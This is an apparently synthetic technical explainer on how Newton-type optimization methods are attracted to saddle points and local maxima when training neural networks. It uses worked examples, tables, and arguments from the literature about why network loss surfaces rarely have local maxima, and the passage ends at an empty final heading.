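# Saddle points and local maxima as failure modes of Newton-type methods in neural network training

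## Loss surfaces, curvature and the Newton step

Training a neural network means adjusting its internal numbers to make the loss, a measure of its error, as small as possible. Newton's method, a classical procedure for such problems, uses both the slope of the loss and its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. Near a minimum, it can converge in far fewer steps than methods that use slope alone. But each Newton step is calculated by setting an approximation of the slope to zero, and the slope is zero at maxima and saddle points as well as at minima. Newton's method can therefore converge to a maximum or to a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others.

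### The loss and its derivatives

A neural network turns an input into an output through a sequence of layers. In the simplest design, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of shifts and applies a simple nonlinear function. The weights and shifts are the network's parameters. In *Optimization Methods for Supervised Machine Learning*, Curtis and Scheinberg (2017) count 59 parameters in a toy network with five inputs, two hidden layers of four units and three outputs, and about 60 million in a network for classifying images.

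Let θ be the list of the network's n parameters. The loss L(θ) is the average, over the training examples, of a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the correct answer. The gradient g is the list of first derivatives of L with respect to each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent, the basic training method, replaces θ with θ − αg at every step, where α is a small number called the step size.

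The Hessian H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss L with respect to parameters i and j. When these derivatives are continuous, H is symmetric, so it has real eigenvalues and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. An eigenvector v is a direction that H only rescales, Hv = λv, and the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss along v. The loss bends upward along v if λ is positive and downward if λ is negative, in which case v is called a direction of negative curvature.

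For example, a network with two weights might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If the input and the target output are both 1, the squared loss is ½(ab − 1)². Its gradient is (b(ab − 1), a(ab − 1)), which is zero when both weights are zero. The Hessian there has rows (0, −1) and (−1, 0), with eigenvalues 1 and −1. From that point, a small equal increase in both weights lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other by the same amount increases it.

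### Kinds of critical point

A critical point is a setting of the parameters at which the gradient is zero. Close to such a point θ* the second-order approximation of the loss is

L(θ*) + ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + … + λₙdₙ²),

where dᵢ is the distance moved along the i-th eigenvector. The signs of the eigenvalues then usually settle the type, as Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, set out in an appendix. If all are positive, the point is a local minimum. If all are negative, it is a local maximum. If both signs occur, it is a saddle point.

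| Function | Hessian eigenvalues at the origin | Type of critical point |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 2, 2 | local minimum |
| −x² − y² | −2, −2 | local maximum |
| 5x² − y² | 10, −2 | saddle |
| x² + y⁴ | 2, 0 | local minimum |
| x² − y³ | 2, 0 | saddle |
| x³ − 3xy² | 0, 0 | saddle |

The lower half of the table lists the cases that the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues do not settle. In one variable, x³ and x⁴ both have zero first and second derivatives at zero, but only x⁴ has a minimum there, since x³ is negative on one side of zero and positive on the other. In two variables, x² + y⁴ and x² − y³ have the same Hessian at the origin, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a saddle. Higher derivatives are needed to distinguish the functions in each pair.

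The monkey saddle, x³ − 3xy², is the standard two-variable example of a degenerate saddle. Three valleys alternate with three ridges around the origin, with valleys for a monkey's two legs and its tail. The Hessian has rows (6x, −6y) and (−6y, −6x), so both eigenvalues are zero at the origin, although Dauphin and colleagues describe the surface as an ordinary saddle with one zero eigenvalue added. At a distance r from the origin the eigenvalues are 6r and −6r, so the surface curves downward in some direction at every point except the origin.

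A critical point is degenerate if its Hessian has at least one zero eigenvalue. Degenerate points can be ordinary and harmless. In the two-weight network, every pair with ab = 1 gives zero loss, so the minima form a curve along which the loss has zero curvature. At a = b = 1, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 2 and 0. Dauphin and colleagues compare such a connected set of minima to the ring at the bottom of a wine bottle.

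Much of the theory concerns strict saddles, which Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) define in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* as critical points where the smallest Hessian eigenvalue is negative. The definition requires only one direction of negative curvature, so it includes local maxima, as *Extending the step-size restriction for gradient descent to avoid strict saddle points* (2019) notes. It excludes the saddle of x² − y³, where the Hessian has no negative eigenvalue and the descent appears only in a higher derivative. *Only Strict Saddles in the Energy Landscape of Predictive Coding Networks?* (2024) calls such points non-strict saddles.

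Strictness also differs from nondegeneracy, which requires that no eigenvalue of the Hessian be zero. *Exploiting Negative Curvature in Deterministic and Stochastic Optimization* (2017) calls nondegeneracy "a much stronger assumption". The Hessian of x² − y² + z³ has eigenvalues 2, −2 and 0 at the origin, so the saddle there is both strict and degenerate. The difference matters for neural networks because symmetries among the weights easily produce zero eigenvalues.

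The index of a critical point is the fraction of its Hessian eigenvalues that are negative, though in pure mathematics the word usually means their number. A nondegenerate minimum has index 0, a nondegenerate maximum has index 1, and the saddle of 5x² − y² has index ½. In a network with a million parameters, a critical point of index 0.01 has ten thousand independent directions of negative curvature.

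A plateau is a region where the loss is almost flat in some directions. The corresponding Hessian eigenvalues are nonzero but close to zero, or small relative to the others. A plateau need not contain a critical point, but the two can look alike on a training curve because the gradient is small, gradient descent moves slowly, and the loss appears to have stopped falling.

### The Newton step

Newton's method replaces the loss near the current parameters by its second-order Taylor approximation. For a step s the approximation is

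q(s) = L(θ) + gᵀs + ½sᵀHs,

where gᵀs is the sum of the products of matching entries. The derivative of q with respect to s is g + Hs. Setting it to zero gives the linear system Hs = −g, and if H has an inverse the solution is the Newton step,

s = −H⁻¹g.

Along each eigenvector, the step equals minus the gradient component divided by the eigenvalue. If H is positive definite, meaning that all its eigenvalues are positive, q is bowl-shaped and s leads to its minimum. But the derivation doesn't require H to be positive definite, and if some eigenvalues are negative, s leads to the saddle point or maximum of q instead. This is why the method can be attracted to saddle points and maxima of the loss.

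Where all the curvature is positive, dividing by it helps greatly. The loss L = 50x² + ½y², for example, forms a long, narrow valley with curvature 100 across it and 1 along it. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent multiplies the displacement from the minimum along each eigenvector by 1 − αλ at every step, as Lee and colleagues show. Starting from x = y = 1, a step size of 0.03 makes the factor for x −2, so x changes sign and doubles in size at every step. Any step size above 0.02 makes x diverge. A step size of 0.01 brings x to 0 in one step but multiplies y by only 0.99, so y takes 459 steps to fall to 0.01. The best constant step size, about 0.0198, still needs 231 steps to bring both coordinates within 0.01 of 0.

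Newton's method reaches the minimum of the valley ½(100x² + y²) in one step from (1, 1). The gradient there is (100, 1), dividing it by the curvatures 100 and 1 gives (1, 1), and subtracting that from the starting point gives the minimum at (0, 0). This works because dividing by the curvatures has the same effect as rescaling the valley. Substituting u = 10x turns it into the round bowl ½(u² + y²), where plain gradient descent with a step size of 1 also reaches the minimum in one step. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) presents Newton's method as gradient descent with the right local rescaling. Without rescaling, the number of gradient descent steps grows in proportion to the ratio of largest to smallest curvature, which is 100 here. Newton's method needs only one step on any quadratic with positive curvature, whatever the ratio.

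Real losses are not quadratic, so one Newton step is not enough to reach a minimum. Near a minimum with a positive definite Hessian, Newton's method converges quadratically. The error after each step is at most a constant times the square of the previous error, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. This guarantee holds only when the method starts close enough to the minimum, but a network begins training from random parameters.

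### Members of the Newton family

The exact Newton method takes the step −H⁻¹g, using the true Hessian H without correcting for negative curvature. Some versions scale this step by a positive factor, which changes its length but not its direction.

Damped Newton methods add a positive constant μ to every eigenvalue before inverting, so that the step becomes −(H + μI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. A large μ gives short steps close to those of gradient descent. (Some textbooks use "damped" for a shortened Newton step instead.)

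Quasi-Newton methods approximate the Hessian or its inverse without computing second derivatives. The best known, BFGS (Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), builds an approximation to the inverse Hessian from changes in the gradient between successive steps and, with suitable safeguards, keeps it positive definite.

Gauss-Newton methods replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, which Vinyals and Povey (2011), in *Krylov Subspace Descent for Deep Learning*, describe as what remains of the Hessian after ignoring the network's nonlinearity in its parameters. This matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is a convex function of the outputs. In the two-weight network, the Gauss-Newton matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²). It equals the Hessian wherever ab = 1, but at the saddle a = b = 0 all its entries are zero, so it omits the Hessian's negative curvature there.

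In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) measured how far a local quadratic describes the training of a real network. They trained a language model of 150 million parameters on 3 billion tokens and saved it after every tenth of the run. From each saved point, they continued training on a quadratic built from the gradient and the Gauss-Newton matrix there. At the largest batch size, quadratics built at the first three saved points predicted the fall in the true loss to within 10% for only 0.3% of the total token budget. One built halfway through the run stayed that accurate for 1.9% of the budget, and one built after 90% of the run did so for the full 10% of the budget tested. The quadratic model was therefore least reliable early in training, when most of the descent remained. Because the Gauss-Newton matrix leaves out negative curvature, the experiment cannot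 show how a quadratic built from the full Hessian would behave.

### Using the Hessian without storing it

The Hessian of a network with a million parameters, which is small by current standards, has 10¹² entries. At the usual four bytes each, these take up 4 terabytes, or 2 terabytes if each symmetric pair is stored only once, while the parameters themselves take up 4 megabytes. For the language model of Meterez and colleagues, the full Hessian would take up about 90 petabytes. Solving Hs = −g by standard factorization takes on the order of n³ operations for n parameters, so a single step for the million-parameter network takes about 10¹⁸.

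Many calculations, however, need only the product of the Hessian with some vector v. That product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along v:

Hv ≈ (g(θ + rv) − g(θ)) / r, for small r.

Two gradients therefore give an approximate answer, though rounding errors spoil it if r is too small. In *Fast Exact Multiplication by the Hessian*, Pearlmutter (1993) differentiated the gradient calculation itself, which gives Hv exactly, up to ordinary rounding. This procedure takes time and memory proportional to n, and about as much computation as another gradient. Equivalently, one can compute the number gᵀv and take its gradient with v held fixed. In the two-weight network, gᵀv is (ab − 1)(bv₁ + av₂), and its gradient at a = b = 0 is (−v₂, −v₁), the same answer as multiplying v by the full matrix.

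Hessian-vector products can be computed even for large networks. *Hessian Surgery* (2026) reports about 5 seconds per product for an image network of 23 million parameters, using 128 images and an ordinary processor. Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, computed products for language models of up to 100 billion parameters. They returned to differences of gradients because that form suits models split across many processors, and each product required about two gradient evaluations. They report a typical error of around 10⁻⁵ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻² in bfloat16, a 16-bit format.

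Multiplying the gradient g by the Hessian H repeatedly gives the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on. All linear combinations of the first K of these vectors form a Krylov subspace. Vinyals and Povey suggest K = 20. For a million parameters, that means storing 20 million numbers instead of the trillion in the full Hessian. Within the subspace, a 20-by-20 matrix replaces the Hessian, and an algorithm can invert it or compute its eigenvalues with very little computation. The conjugate gradient method, a standard solver for linear systems with a positive definite matrix, finds its approximations to the Newton step in the same subspace. In the narrow valley, two vectors are enough because g = (100, 1) and Hg = (10,000, 1) span the plane, so the exact Newton step is a combination of them.

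With millions of dimensions, a short sequence of products with H captures much less. Each multiplication by H enlarges the components along strongly curved directions relative to the rest, so the subspace represents the largest positive and negative eigenvalues well but the small ones poorly. Meterez and colleagues criticize earlier spectra of large language models for this reason, which were computed from only 10 to 20 products. This weakness matters when classifying critical points, because a single small negative eigenvalue makes an apparent minimum a saddle.

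## Why Newton's method is drawn to saddle points and maxima

Newton's method began as a way to solve equations. Murray (2010), in *Newton-type Methods*, credits Thomas Simpson with extending it to minimization by using it to find a point where the gradient is zero. Near any critical point whose Hessian has no zero eigenvalue, the Newton step leads toward that point, whether it is a minimum, a maximum or a saddle point.

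### The step near a critical point

From here on, η denotes the step size and α the damping constant, replacing the earlier α and μ. Let θ* be a critical point with no zero eigenvalues, and let dᵢ be the displacement from it along the i-th eigenvector. Close to θ*, the gradient component along that eigenvector is approximately λᵢdᵢ, so each gradient descent step multiplies dᵢ by 1 − ηλᵢ, as in the narrow valley. If λᵢ is positive and η is below 2/λᵢ, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and the displacement shrinks. If λᵢ is negative, the factor is greater than 1 and the displacement grows. Gradient descent therefore approaches θ* along directions that curve upward and leaves it along directions that curve downward.

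Newton's method divides the same gradient component by the curvature. The step is −λᵢdᵢ/λᵢ = −dᵢ, which cancels the displacement regardless of the eigenvalue's size or sign. Where λᵢ is negative, the division reverses the gradient descent step, so Newton's method moves toward θ* and raises the loss by ½|λᵢ|dᵢ² along that direction. Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues concluded in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization* (2014) that saddle points, which repel gradient descent, attract Newton's method. Dauphin and colleagues based their own analysis on this argument.

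Frye (2020), in *Finding Critical and Gradient-Flat Points of Deep Neural Network Loss Functions*, proves that on a quadratic loss, where the Hessian is constant, one Newton step from any starting point reaches a point of zero gradient if the Hessian is invertible. Truong, To and colleagues (2020), in *A fast and simple modification of Newton's method*, point out that this includes quadratics whose Hessian has negative eigenvalues, where the point of zero gradient is a saddle point or maximum.

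### Both methods on one saddle

The loss 5x² − y² has a saddle at the origin, with curvature 10 along x and −2 along y. At the point (1, 0.1), its gradient is (10, −0.2). Newton's method divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction, which gives (1, 0.1), and subtracts the result from the starting point. This step lands exactly on the saddle at (0, 0), and the method stays there because the gradient is zero.

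Gradient descent with a step size of 0.05 multiplies x by 0.5 and y by 1.1 at every step.

| Steps taken | Gradient descent (x, y) | Loss | Newton (x, y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0.1) | 4.99 | (1, 0.1) | 4.99 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.11) | 1.24 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.063, 0.146) | −0.002 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 10 | (0.001, 0.259) | −0.067 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 25 | (0.000, 1.083) | −1.17 | (0, 0) | 0 |

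Gradient descent also moves toward the saddle at first, because x is much larger than y. It comes within 0.16 of the origin after four steps, then moves away along y while the loss keeps falling. It would converge to the saddle only if y started at exactly zero.

Gradient descent can be slow here, as in the narrow valley. If the curvature along y were −0.001, the same step size would multiply y by only 1.00005 per step, and y would take about 46,000 steps to grow tenfold. Newton's rescaling removes this slowness, but it also reverses the step along any direction of negative curvature.

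### A loss and its negative give the same step

Newton's method takes the same step on a loss L and on its negative, −L. The gradient and Hessian of −L are −g and −H, so its Newton step is −(−H)⁻¹(−g) = −H⁻¹g, the same as for L. Since a minimum of L is a maximum of −L, any Newton run that converges to a minimum of L would also converge to a maximum if the loss were −L. Gradient descent does not have this symmetry, because changing the sign of the loss reverses its step.

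The same reasoning applies to saddles, one direction at a time. If the loss has the form f₁(x) + f₂(y), the Newton step along y is −f₂′/f₂″, which is the same for f₂ and −f₂. The losses 5x² + y² and 5x² − y² therefore produce identical Newton steps from every point, though the origin is a minimum of the first and a saddle of the second.

A short Newton step reliably reduces the length of the gradient, but it may raise or lower the loss. Frye derives the gradient of ½‖g‖², half the squared length, as Hg. The slope of ½‖g‖² along the Newton step is then (Hg)ᵀ(−H⁻¹g) = −‖g‖², which is negative wherever H is invertible and g is not zero.

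This property is useful in constrained optimization, where the solution is a saddle point of the Lagrangian, a function that combines the objective with the constraints. *Exploring an Alternative Line-Search Method for Lagrange-Newton Optimization* (2026) uses Newton's method to reach such points and observes that, near a saddle, neither a decrease nor an increase in the function indicates progress.

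### Shortened and damped steps

Taking smaller steps, or adding a little damping, does not necessarily remove the attraction. A step with both changes is −η(H + αI)⁻¹g. Along an eigenvector with curvature λ, the gradient component is λd and the damped curvature is λ + α. The step is therefore −ηλd/(λ + α), and it multiplies the displacement by

1 − ηλ/(λ + α).

Without damping, this factor is 1 − η for every eigenvalue, positive or negative. Cutting the Newton step to a twentieth of its length makes the factor 0.95, so the method takes 90 steps to reduce its distance from the saddle to 1% of the original, but it still converges there. Truong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from earlier work on polynomials, in which Newton's method with random complex step sizes could find every root. They argue that such a method can converge to every kind of critical point when applied to a gradient.

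With damping, the method moves away from the critical point along a direction of negative curvature if α exceeds |λ|, because the damped curvature is then positive and the factor is greater than 1. If α is smaller than |λ|, the damped curvature is still negative and the factor is 1 − η|λ|/(|λ| − α), so the critical point still attracts along that direction provided that η is below 2(|λ| − α)/|λ|. When α is just below |λ|, the damped curvature is close to zero and the step overshoots.

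For 5x² − y² and a step size of 0.1, the factors are as follows.

| Damping α | Factor along x | Factor along y | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | converges to the saddle |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.80 | converges to the saddle |
| 1.99 | 0.92 | −19 | overshoots widely along y |
| 3 | 0.92 | 1.20 | leaves along y |
| 20 | 0.97 | 1.01 | leaves slowly along y |

Adding a damping constant of 1 strengthens the attraction along y. It changes the curvature from −2 to −1, and dividing the gradient by a number with half the magnitude doubles the step toward the saddle.

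Pascanu and colleagues therefore require α to exceed the size of the most negative eigenvalue, which shortens the steps in the other directions. Rowan (2025), in *Nonlinear Discretizations and Newton's Method*, set both η and α to 0.05 when training a small network. With those settings, the iterates are still attracted to saddle points and maxima along every direction with curvature below about −0.051.

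### A circle and a torus

Rowan illustrates the attraction with two fitting problems small enough to draw. In one, a point on the unit circle, (cos θ, sin θ), is fitted to the target (2, 2), with the angle θ as the only parameter. The loss is the squared distance, 9 − 4(cos θ + sin θ). Its derivative is zero where the line from the target meets the circle at a right angle, which happens at the nearest point, θ = π/4, and the farthest, θ = 5π/4. The second derivative is 4√2 at the nearest point and −4√2 at the farthest, so the loss has one minimum and one maximum. (Rowan's values, ±2√2, omit a factor of 2.) A model that is linear in its parameters has no such maximum, because its possible outputs form a flat surface with no farthest point.

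If φ is the angle in radians from the nearest minimum or maximum, each Newton step replaces φ with φ − tan φ. Because the tangent repeats every half turn, the minimum and maximum attract equal shares of the starting angles. A start within about 67 degrees of either point converges to it, and starts in between can converge to either. For example, a start 1.4 radians (80 degrees) from the minimum converges to the maximum, even though the curvature at the start is positive.

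The other problem is to find the point on the surface of an elliptical torus nearest to the center of the ring. An elliptical torus is a ring-shaped tube whose central line is an ellipse. Two angles locate a point on its surface, one around the ring and one around the tube. Rowan gives the ring a radius of 1, stretched to 1.2 along one axis, and the tube a radius of 0.35. The loss then has eight critical points: two minima, two maxima and four saddles. They lie where the axes of the ellipse cross the inner and outer sides of the ring.

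| Position | Type | Number | Hessian eigenvalues (ring, tube) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inner side, short axis | minimum | 2 | 0.37, 0.70 | 0.42 |
| inner side, long axis | saddle | 2 | −0.37, 0.90 | 0.61 |
| outer side, short axis | saddle | 2 | 1.60, −0.70 | 1.82 |
| outer side, long axis | maximum | 2 | −1.60, −1.12 | 2.62 |

Rowan printed Hessians for one minimum, one outer saddle and one maximum. They match these values after rounding, except that Rowan has 3.7 where the dimensions of the torus give 0.37.

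Three Newton runs from random angles ended at those three points. Rowan then plotted 25 runs from random starts and concluded that the exact Newton method converges to minima no more readily than to other critical points. The plot illustrates this claim but doesn't quantify it, because Rowan does not count the endpoints by type. The local argument does show that the method converges to each of the eight points from starting angles close enough to it.

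### When the Newton step points uphill

The slope of the loss along the Newton step is gᵀs = −gᵀH⁻¹g. If gᵢ is the gradient component along the i-th eigenvector, this equals

−(g₁²/λ₁ + g₂²/λ₂ + … + gₙ²/λₙ).

The Newton step −H⁻¹g points downhill when all eigenvalues of H are positive and uphill when all are negative. When the eigenvalues have both signs, the step points uphill if the sum of gᵢ²/|λᵢ| over the directions of negative curvature exceeds the sum over the directions of positive curvature.

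Weak negative curvature carries a large weight in this comparison. Suppose the gradient is 10 along a direction of curvature 10 and 0.2 along a direction of curvature −0.001. The sum is 10 for positive curvature and 40 for negative curvature, so the step points uphill even though almost all of the gradient lies along the direction of positive curvature.

Near a critical point, gᵢ = λᵢdᵢ, and the expression in brackets becomes λ₁d₁² + … + λₙdₙ². This is twice the amount by which the current loss exceeds the loss at the critical point. Near a saddle, the Newton step therefore points downhill if the current loss is higher than the loss at the saddle, and uphill if it is lower. On 5x² − y², the step from (1, 0.1) lowers the loss from 4.99 to 0, while the step from (0.1, 1) raises it from −0.95 to 0.

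A falling loss is therefore no evidence that the method is converging to a minimum. Truong and colleagues tested Newton's method on a toy model of protein folding with three angles as parameters. From one random start, it lowered the energy from 2.6 billion to about 300,000 in 17 steps and stopped there with a gradient of 0.000006. The lowest energy they found was about 14. Newton's method with random step lengths ended at about the same energy as the standard method. Truong and colleagues do not report whether the endpoint was a saddle point, a maximum or a poor local minimum.

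A line search tries shorter and shorter fractions of a step until one lowers the loss enough. From (0.1, 1) on the saddle surface, every fraction of the Newton step raises the loss, so the method stalls. Gradient descent would continue without difficulty, because the gradient there is (1, −2), which is not zero. From (1, 0.1), the line search accepts the full Newton step and the method lands on the saddle point.

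TU Berlin's lecture slides *Newton Method & Steepest Descent* give a fallback for the stalled case. If gᵀs is positive, the algorithm replaces the Newton step with a gradient descent step, or increases the damping and tries again. This prevents the stall at (0.1, 1), but the algorithm still accepts the Newton step from (1, 0.1) because gᵀs is not positive there.

Reversing the whole step when it points uphill is also unreliable. Murray explains that this corrects the components along negative curvature but spoils those along positive curvature. The step can also be perpendicular to the gradient, and then neither it nor its reverse points downhill. For the loss 5x² − y², this happens on the two lines where y² = 5x². The loss is zero along both lines, and the Newton step follows them straight to the saddle. Murray recommends reversing only the components along negative curvature, which is the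 idea behind the saddle-free Newton method.

### How far the attraction reaches

Murray proves that if a function of one variable has a continuous derivative that is not zero at a root, Newton's method converges to that root from any starting point close enough to it. Convergence is quadratic if the derivative also does not change too abruptly. For a loss with many parameters, the corresponding condition is that the Hessian is invertible throughout a ball around the critical point. The theorem requires nonzero curvature but allows either sign, so Newton's method converges as fast to a saddle or a maximum as to a minimum.

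Farther away, the curvature at the current point may differ greatly from the curvature at the critical point. *Exploring an Alternative Line-Search Method for Lagrange-Newton Optimization* notes that a Newton step may then move farther from the critical point. Newton's method can oscillate or diverge even on a loss with no saddle points. For example, √(1 + x²) curves upward everywhere, and its only critical point is a minimum at zero. Each Newton step replaces x with −x³, so the iterates converge from any start between −1 and 1, alternate between 1 and −1 from a start at 1, and exceed 2,000 after four steps from a start at 1.1.

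The argument also doesn't cover degenerate critical points, where the Hessian has no inverse. Newton's method can still converge to these points. On the monkey saddle x³ − 3xy², for example, each step halves both coordinates, so the method converges to the saddle from every starting point, but linearly rather than quadratically. Singular Hessians can also stop a Newton-type method before it reaches any critical point. This can happen at the gradient-flat points Frye describes, where the gradient is not zero but lies entirely in directions of zero curvature.

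## Why neural network losses have few local maxima

Newton's method can converge to a local maximum, as it does on the circle and the torus. With the usual loss functions and architectures, this is rarely a risk in training neural networks. Their losses have few local maxima because the loss nearly always curves upward along some direction in the last layer's parameters.

At a local maximum, no small move in any direction raises the loss. A point is therefore not a local maximum if the loss is strictly convex, or curves upward, along some line through it. For any two points on that line at equal distances on either side, the average loss is higher than the loss at the original point, so moving to at least one of them raises the loss.

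### Squared error with an output bias

Most networks end in a linear layer. On training example k, the last hidden layer produces a list of numbers zₖ, called features, and the network's output is fₖ = w·zₖ + c, where w holds the output weights and c is the output bias. With N examples and targets yₖ, the squared-error loss is

L = (1/2N) Σ (fₖ − yₖ)².

Changing the output bias c by t changes every output by t, so if the loss L is half the mean squared error, it becomes L + tē + ½t², where ē is the average error. The average of the losses for t and −t is L + ½t², so at least one of the two changes raises the loss by at least ½t². This holds for any nonzero t, however small, and at every setting of the parameters, so the loss has no local maximum.

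Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2021) used this argument for networks with one hidden layer in *Landscape analysis for shallow neural networks*. They point out that it holds for any target, architecture and activation function (the nonlinear function each hidden unit applies), as long as the output is linear in c. The argument uses no derivatives in the other parameters, so it also covers points where the loss has a kink. It rules out both strict and flat-topped maxima.

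The same fact follows from the Hessian, whose diagonal entry for c is exactly 1. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at least as large as any diagonal entry, so the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 1 or more wherever it exists, and no critical point can have index 1.

### Squared error without an output bias

If the network has no output bias, the output weights can take its place. Moving w along a vector u changes output k by u·zₖ, and the second derivative of the loss along u is the average of (u·zₖ)². The block of the Hessian for the output weights is therefore

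M = (1/N) Σ zₖzₖᵀ,

the second-moment matrix of the features. It has no negative eigenvalues, and it has a positive one unless every feature is zero on every training example.

*A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2026) takes the same step for networks with one hidden layer. It then concludes that the loss must be constant around any local maximum, but the calculation omits the existing output weight, so it is valid only if that weight is zero. A network that squares its hidden value, with loss ½(a²b − 1)², is a counterexample. The loss has a local maximum of ½ at a = 0 and b = 1, but it is not constant nearby, because it falls when a moves away from zero. The Hessian there has eigenvalues 0 and −2, so the maximum is degenerate.

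Starting from a = 0.1 and b = 1, Newton's method approaches the origin, which is a degenerate saddle, rather than this maximum. The first step leads to about a = 0.049 and b = 0.49, and later steps also roughly halve both weights.

For some activation functions, a local maximum is impossible even when the features vanish. Rowan's regression networks have no output bias, but each unit in the last hidden layer has a bias and a tanh activation. Suppose every feature is zero at all the training points. If a unit's output weight is zero, changing it to a small nonzero value leaves the loss unchanged. Since tanh(−t) = −tanh t, shifting the unit's bias by t or by −t then changes the outputs by equal and opposite amounts, and at least one of the shifts raises the loss. These networks therefore have no local maxima. Rowan never saw a network run end at a maximum but left the possibility open.

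Weight decay, a common penalty on the squared length of the parameter vector, also removes the exception. It adds the same positive constant to the curvature in every direction, so the loss is strictly convex in the output weights even where all the features vanish.

### Cross-entropy

Classifiers usually have one output fⱼ per class. The softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities pⱼ, which are proportional to exp(fⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is the average of −log p for the correct class. If the outputs for one example move along a vector u, the second derivative of its loss is

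Σ pⱼuⱼ² − (Σ pⱼuⱼ)².

This curvature is the variance of uⱼ under the probabilities pⱼ. It is zero only if all the uⱼ are equal, in which case every output changes by the same amount and the probabilities stay the same. The curvature along the bias of class j is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) over the training examples, which is positive whenever there are at least two classes. The loss of a classifier with trained output biases therefore has no local maxima.

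*On the loss landscape of a class of deep neural networks* (Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein, 2018) shows that, without output biases, the Hessian block for the weights into class j is the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)zₖzₖᵀ, which is zero only if all the features are zero on the data. The paper uses this to rule out local maxima in deep networks with extra connections to the output layer, although this part of the proof does not depend on those connections.

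Adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves the loss unchanged, as does adding vectors perpendicular to the features of every training example. The loss is usually curved in a third direction, which multiplies all the outputs by a common factor. *On the Quality of the Initial Basin in Overspecified Neural Networks* (2015) proves that cross-entropy is strictly convex in this factor if the outputs for at least one example differ between classes.

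Unlike with squared error, the upward curvature of cross-entropy can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the network assigns a class a probability of 0.999 on every example, the curvature in that class's bias is only about 0.001. A confident classifier's loss can therefore be nearly flat, but it can't be at a maximum because the curvature is still positive.

### Piecewise linear activations

Botev, Ritter and Barber (2017), in *Practical Gauss-Newton Optimisation for Deep Learning*, rule out most maxima with a different argument that uses all the layers. They assume that the loss is convex in the network's outputs and that the activation functions are piecewise linear. The most common such function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its second derivative is zero except at an input of zero, where it is undefined.

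Their proof works backward through the network. Let Kₗ be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss for one example with respect to the inputs of the units in layer l. Then

Kₗ = BWᵀKₗ₊₁WB + D,

where W holds the weights of the next layer, B is a diagonal matrix of the activation functions' slopes, and D is a diagonal matrix that contains their second derivatives. For piecewise linear activations D is zero away from the kinks. If Kₗ₊₁ has no negative eigenvalues, neither does Kₗ, and the convexity of the loss supplies the starting point at the output. It follows that the block of the Hessian for each layer's weights has no negative eigenvalues.

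The trace of the Hessian is the sum of its eigenvalues, and it also equals the sum of the traces of these blocks. The trace can't be negative, so the eigenvalues can't all be negative. Any negative curvature must come from changing the weights of two or more layers together. At the saddle of the two-weight network, for example, it comes entirely from the interaction between a and b.

Botev and colleagues conclude that the loss has "no differentiable strict local maxima", meaning that any strict local maxima lie at points where the loss is not differentiable. Their proof assumes that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is negative at a strict maximum. This is false for degenerate maxima, such as that of −x⁴ at zero, where the second derivative is zero.

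Milne (2018), in *Piecewise Strong Convexity of Neural Networks*, rules out these degenerate cases for ReLU networks with squared error. Wherever the loss is smooth, it is subharmonic, meaning the trace of its Hessian is never negative. The value of a subharmonic function at any point is at most its average over a small sphere around that point, so the loss can have a local maximum there only if it is constant nearby. The function −x⁴ is not subharmonic because its second derivative is negative on both sides of zero. Milne's networks also apply a ReLU to the output, so the proof does not need a linear output layer.

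*Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016) had already proved that the loss has no local maxima for deep linear networks, which have no activation functions. Milne's argument is a shorter proof of this.

### Constant regions and kinks

The results of Botev and colleagues and of Milne leave two exceptions. One involves "dead" ReLU units, whose input is negative on every training example and whose output is therefore always zero. If all the units in the last hidden layer are dead and there is no output bias, the network outputs zero, and small changes to the parameters don't change its output. Every point in this region is both a local maximum and a local minimum, in the weak sense that no nearby point is higher or lower. The gradient and the Hessian are zero there, so the exact Newton step is undefined.

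With an output bias, dead units produce poor local minima instead. Cheridito and colleagues studied ReLU networks with one hidden layer fitted to a straight line. For the line y = x between 0 and 1, the best a network can do when all its units are dead is output the constant ½, which gives an integrated squared error of 1/12. This is a local minimum because changing the output bias raises the loss, while small changes in the other parameters leave it unchanged.

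Maxima at kinks can be strict. *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs* (2017) analyzes a network that applies one filter, followed by a ReLU, to k non-overlapping patches of the input and averages the results. Only the filter is trained, so there are no trainable output weights or biases. If k is greater than 1, the loss has a strict local maximum where the filter is zero.

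A smaller example is a network with output ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a| and a target of 1. Its loss, ½(|a| − 1)², has a sharp peak at a = 0, but the curvature is 1 on both sides. At a = 0.1, the gradient is −0.9, so the Newton step goes directly to the minimum at a = 1.

Newton's method cannot converge to a sharp peak like this one. Each step s satisfies g = −Hs, where g is the gradient and H is the Hessian. If the steps shrink to zero and H stays bounded, g must also shrink to zero, but near this peak the size of g stays close to 1.

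### Networks that do have smooth maxima

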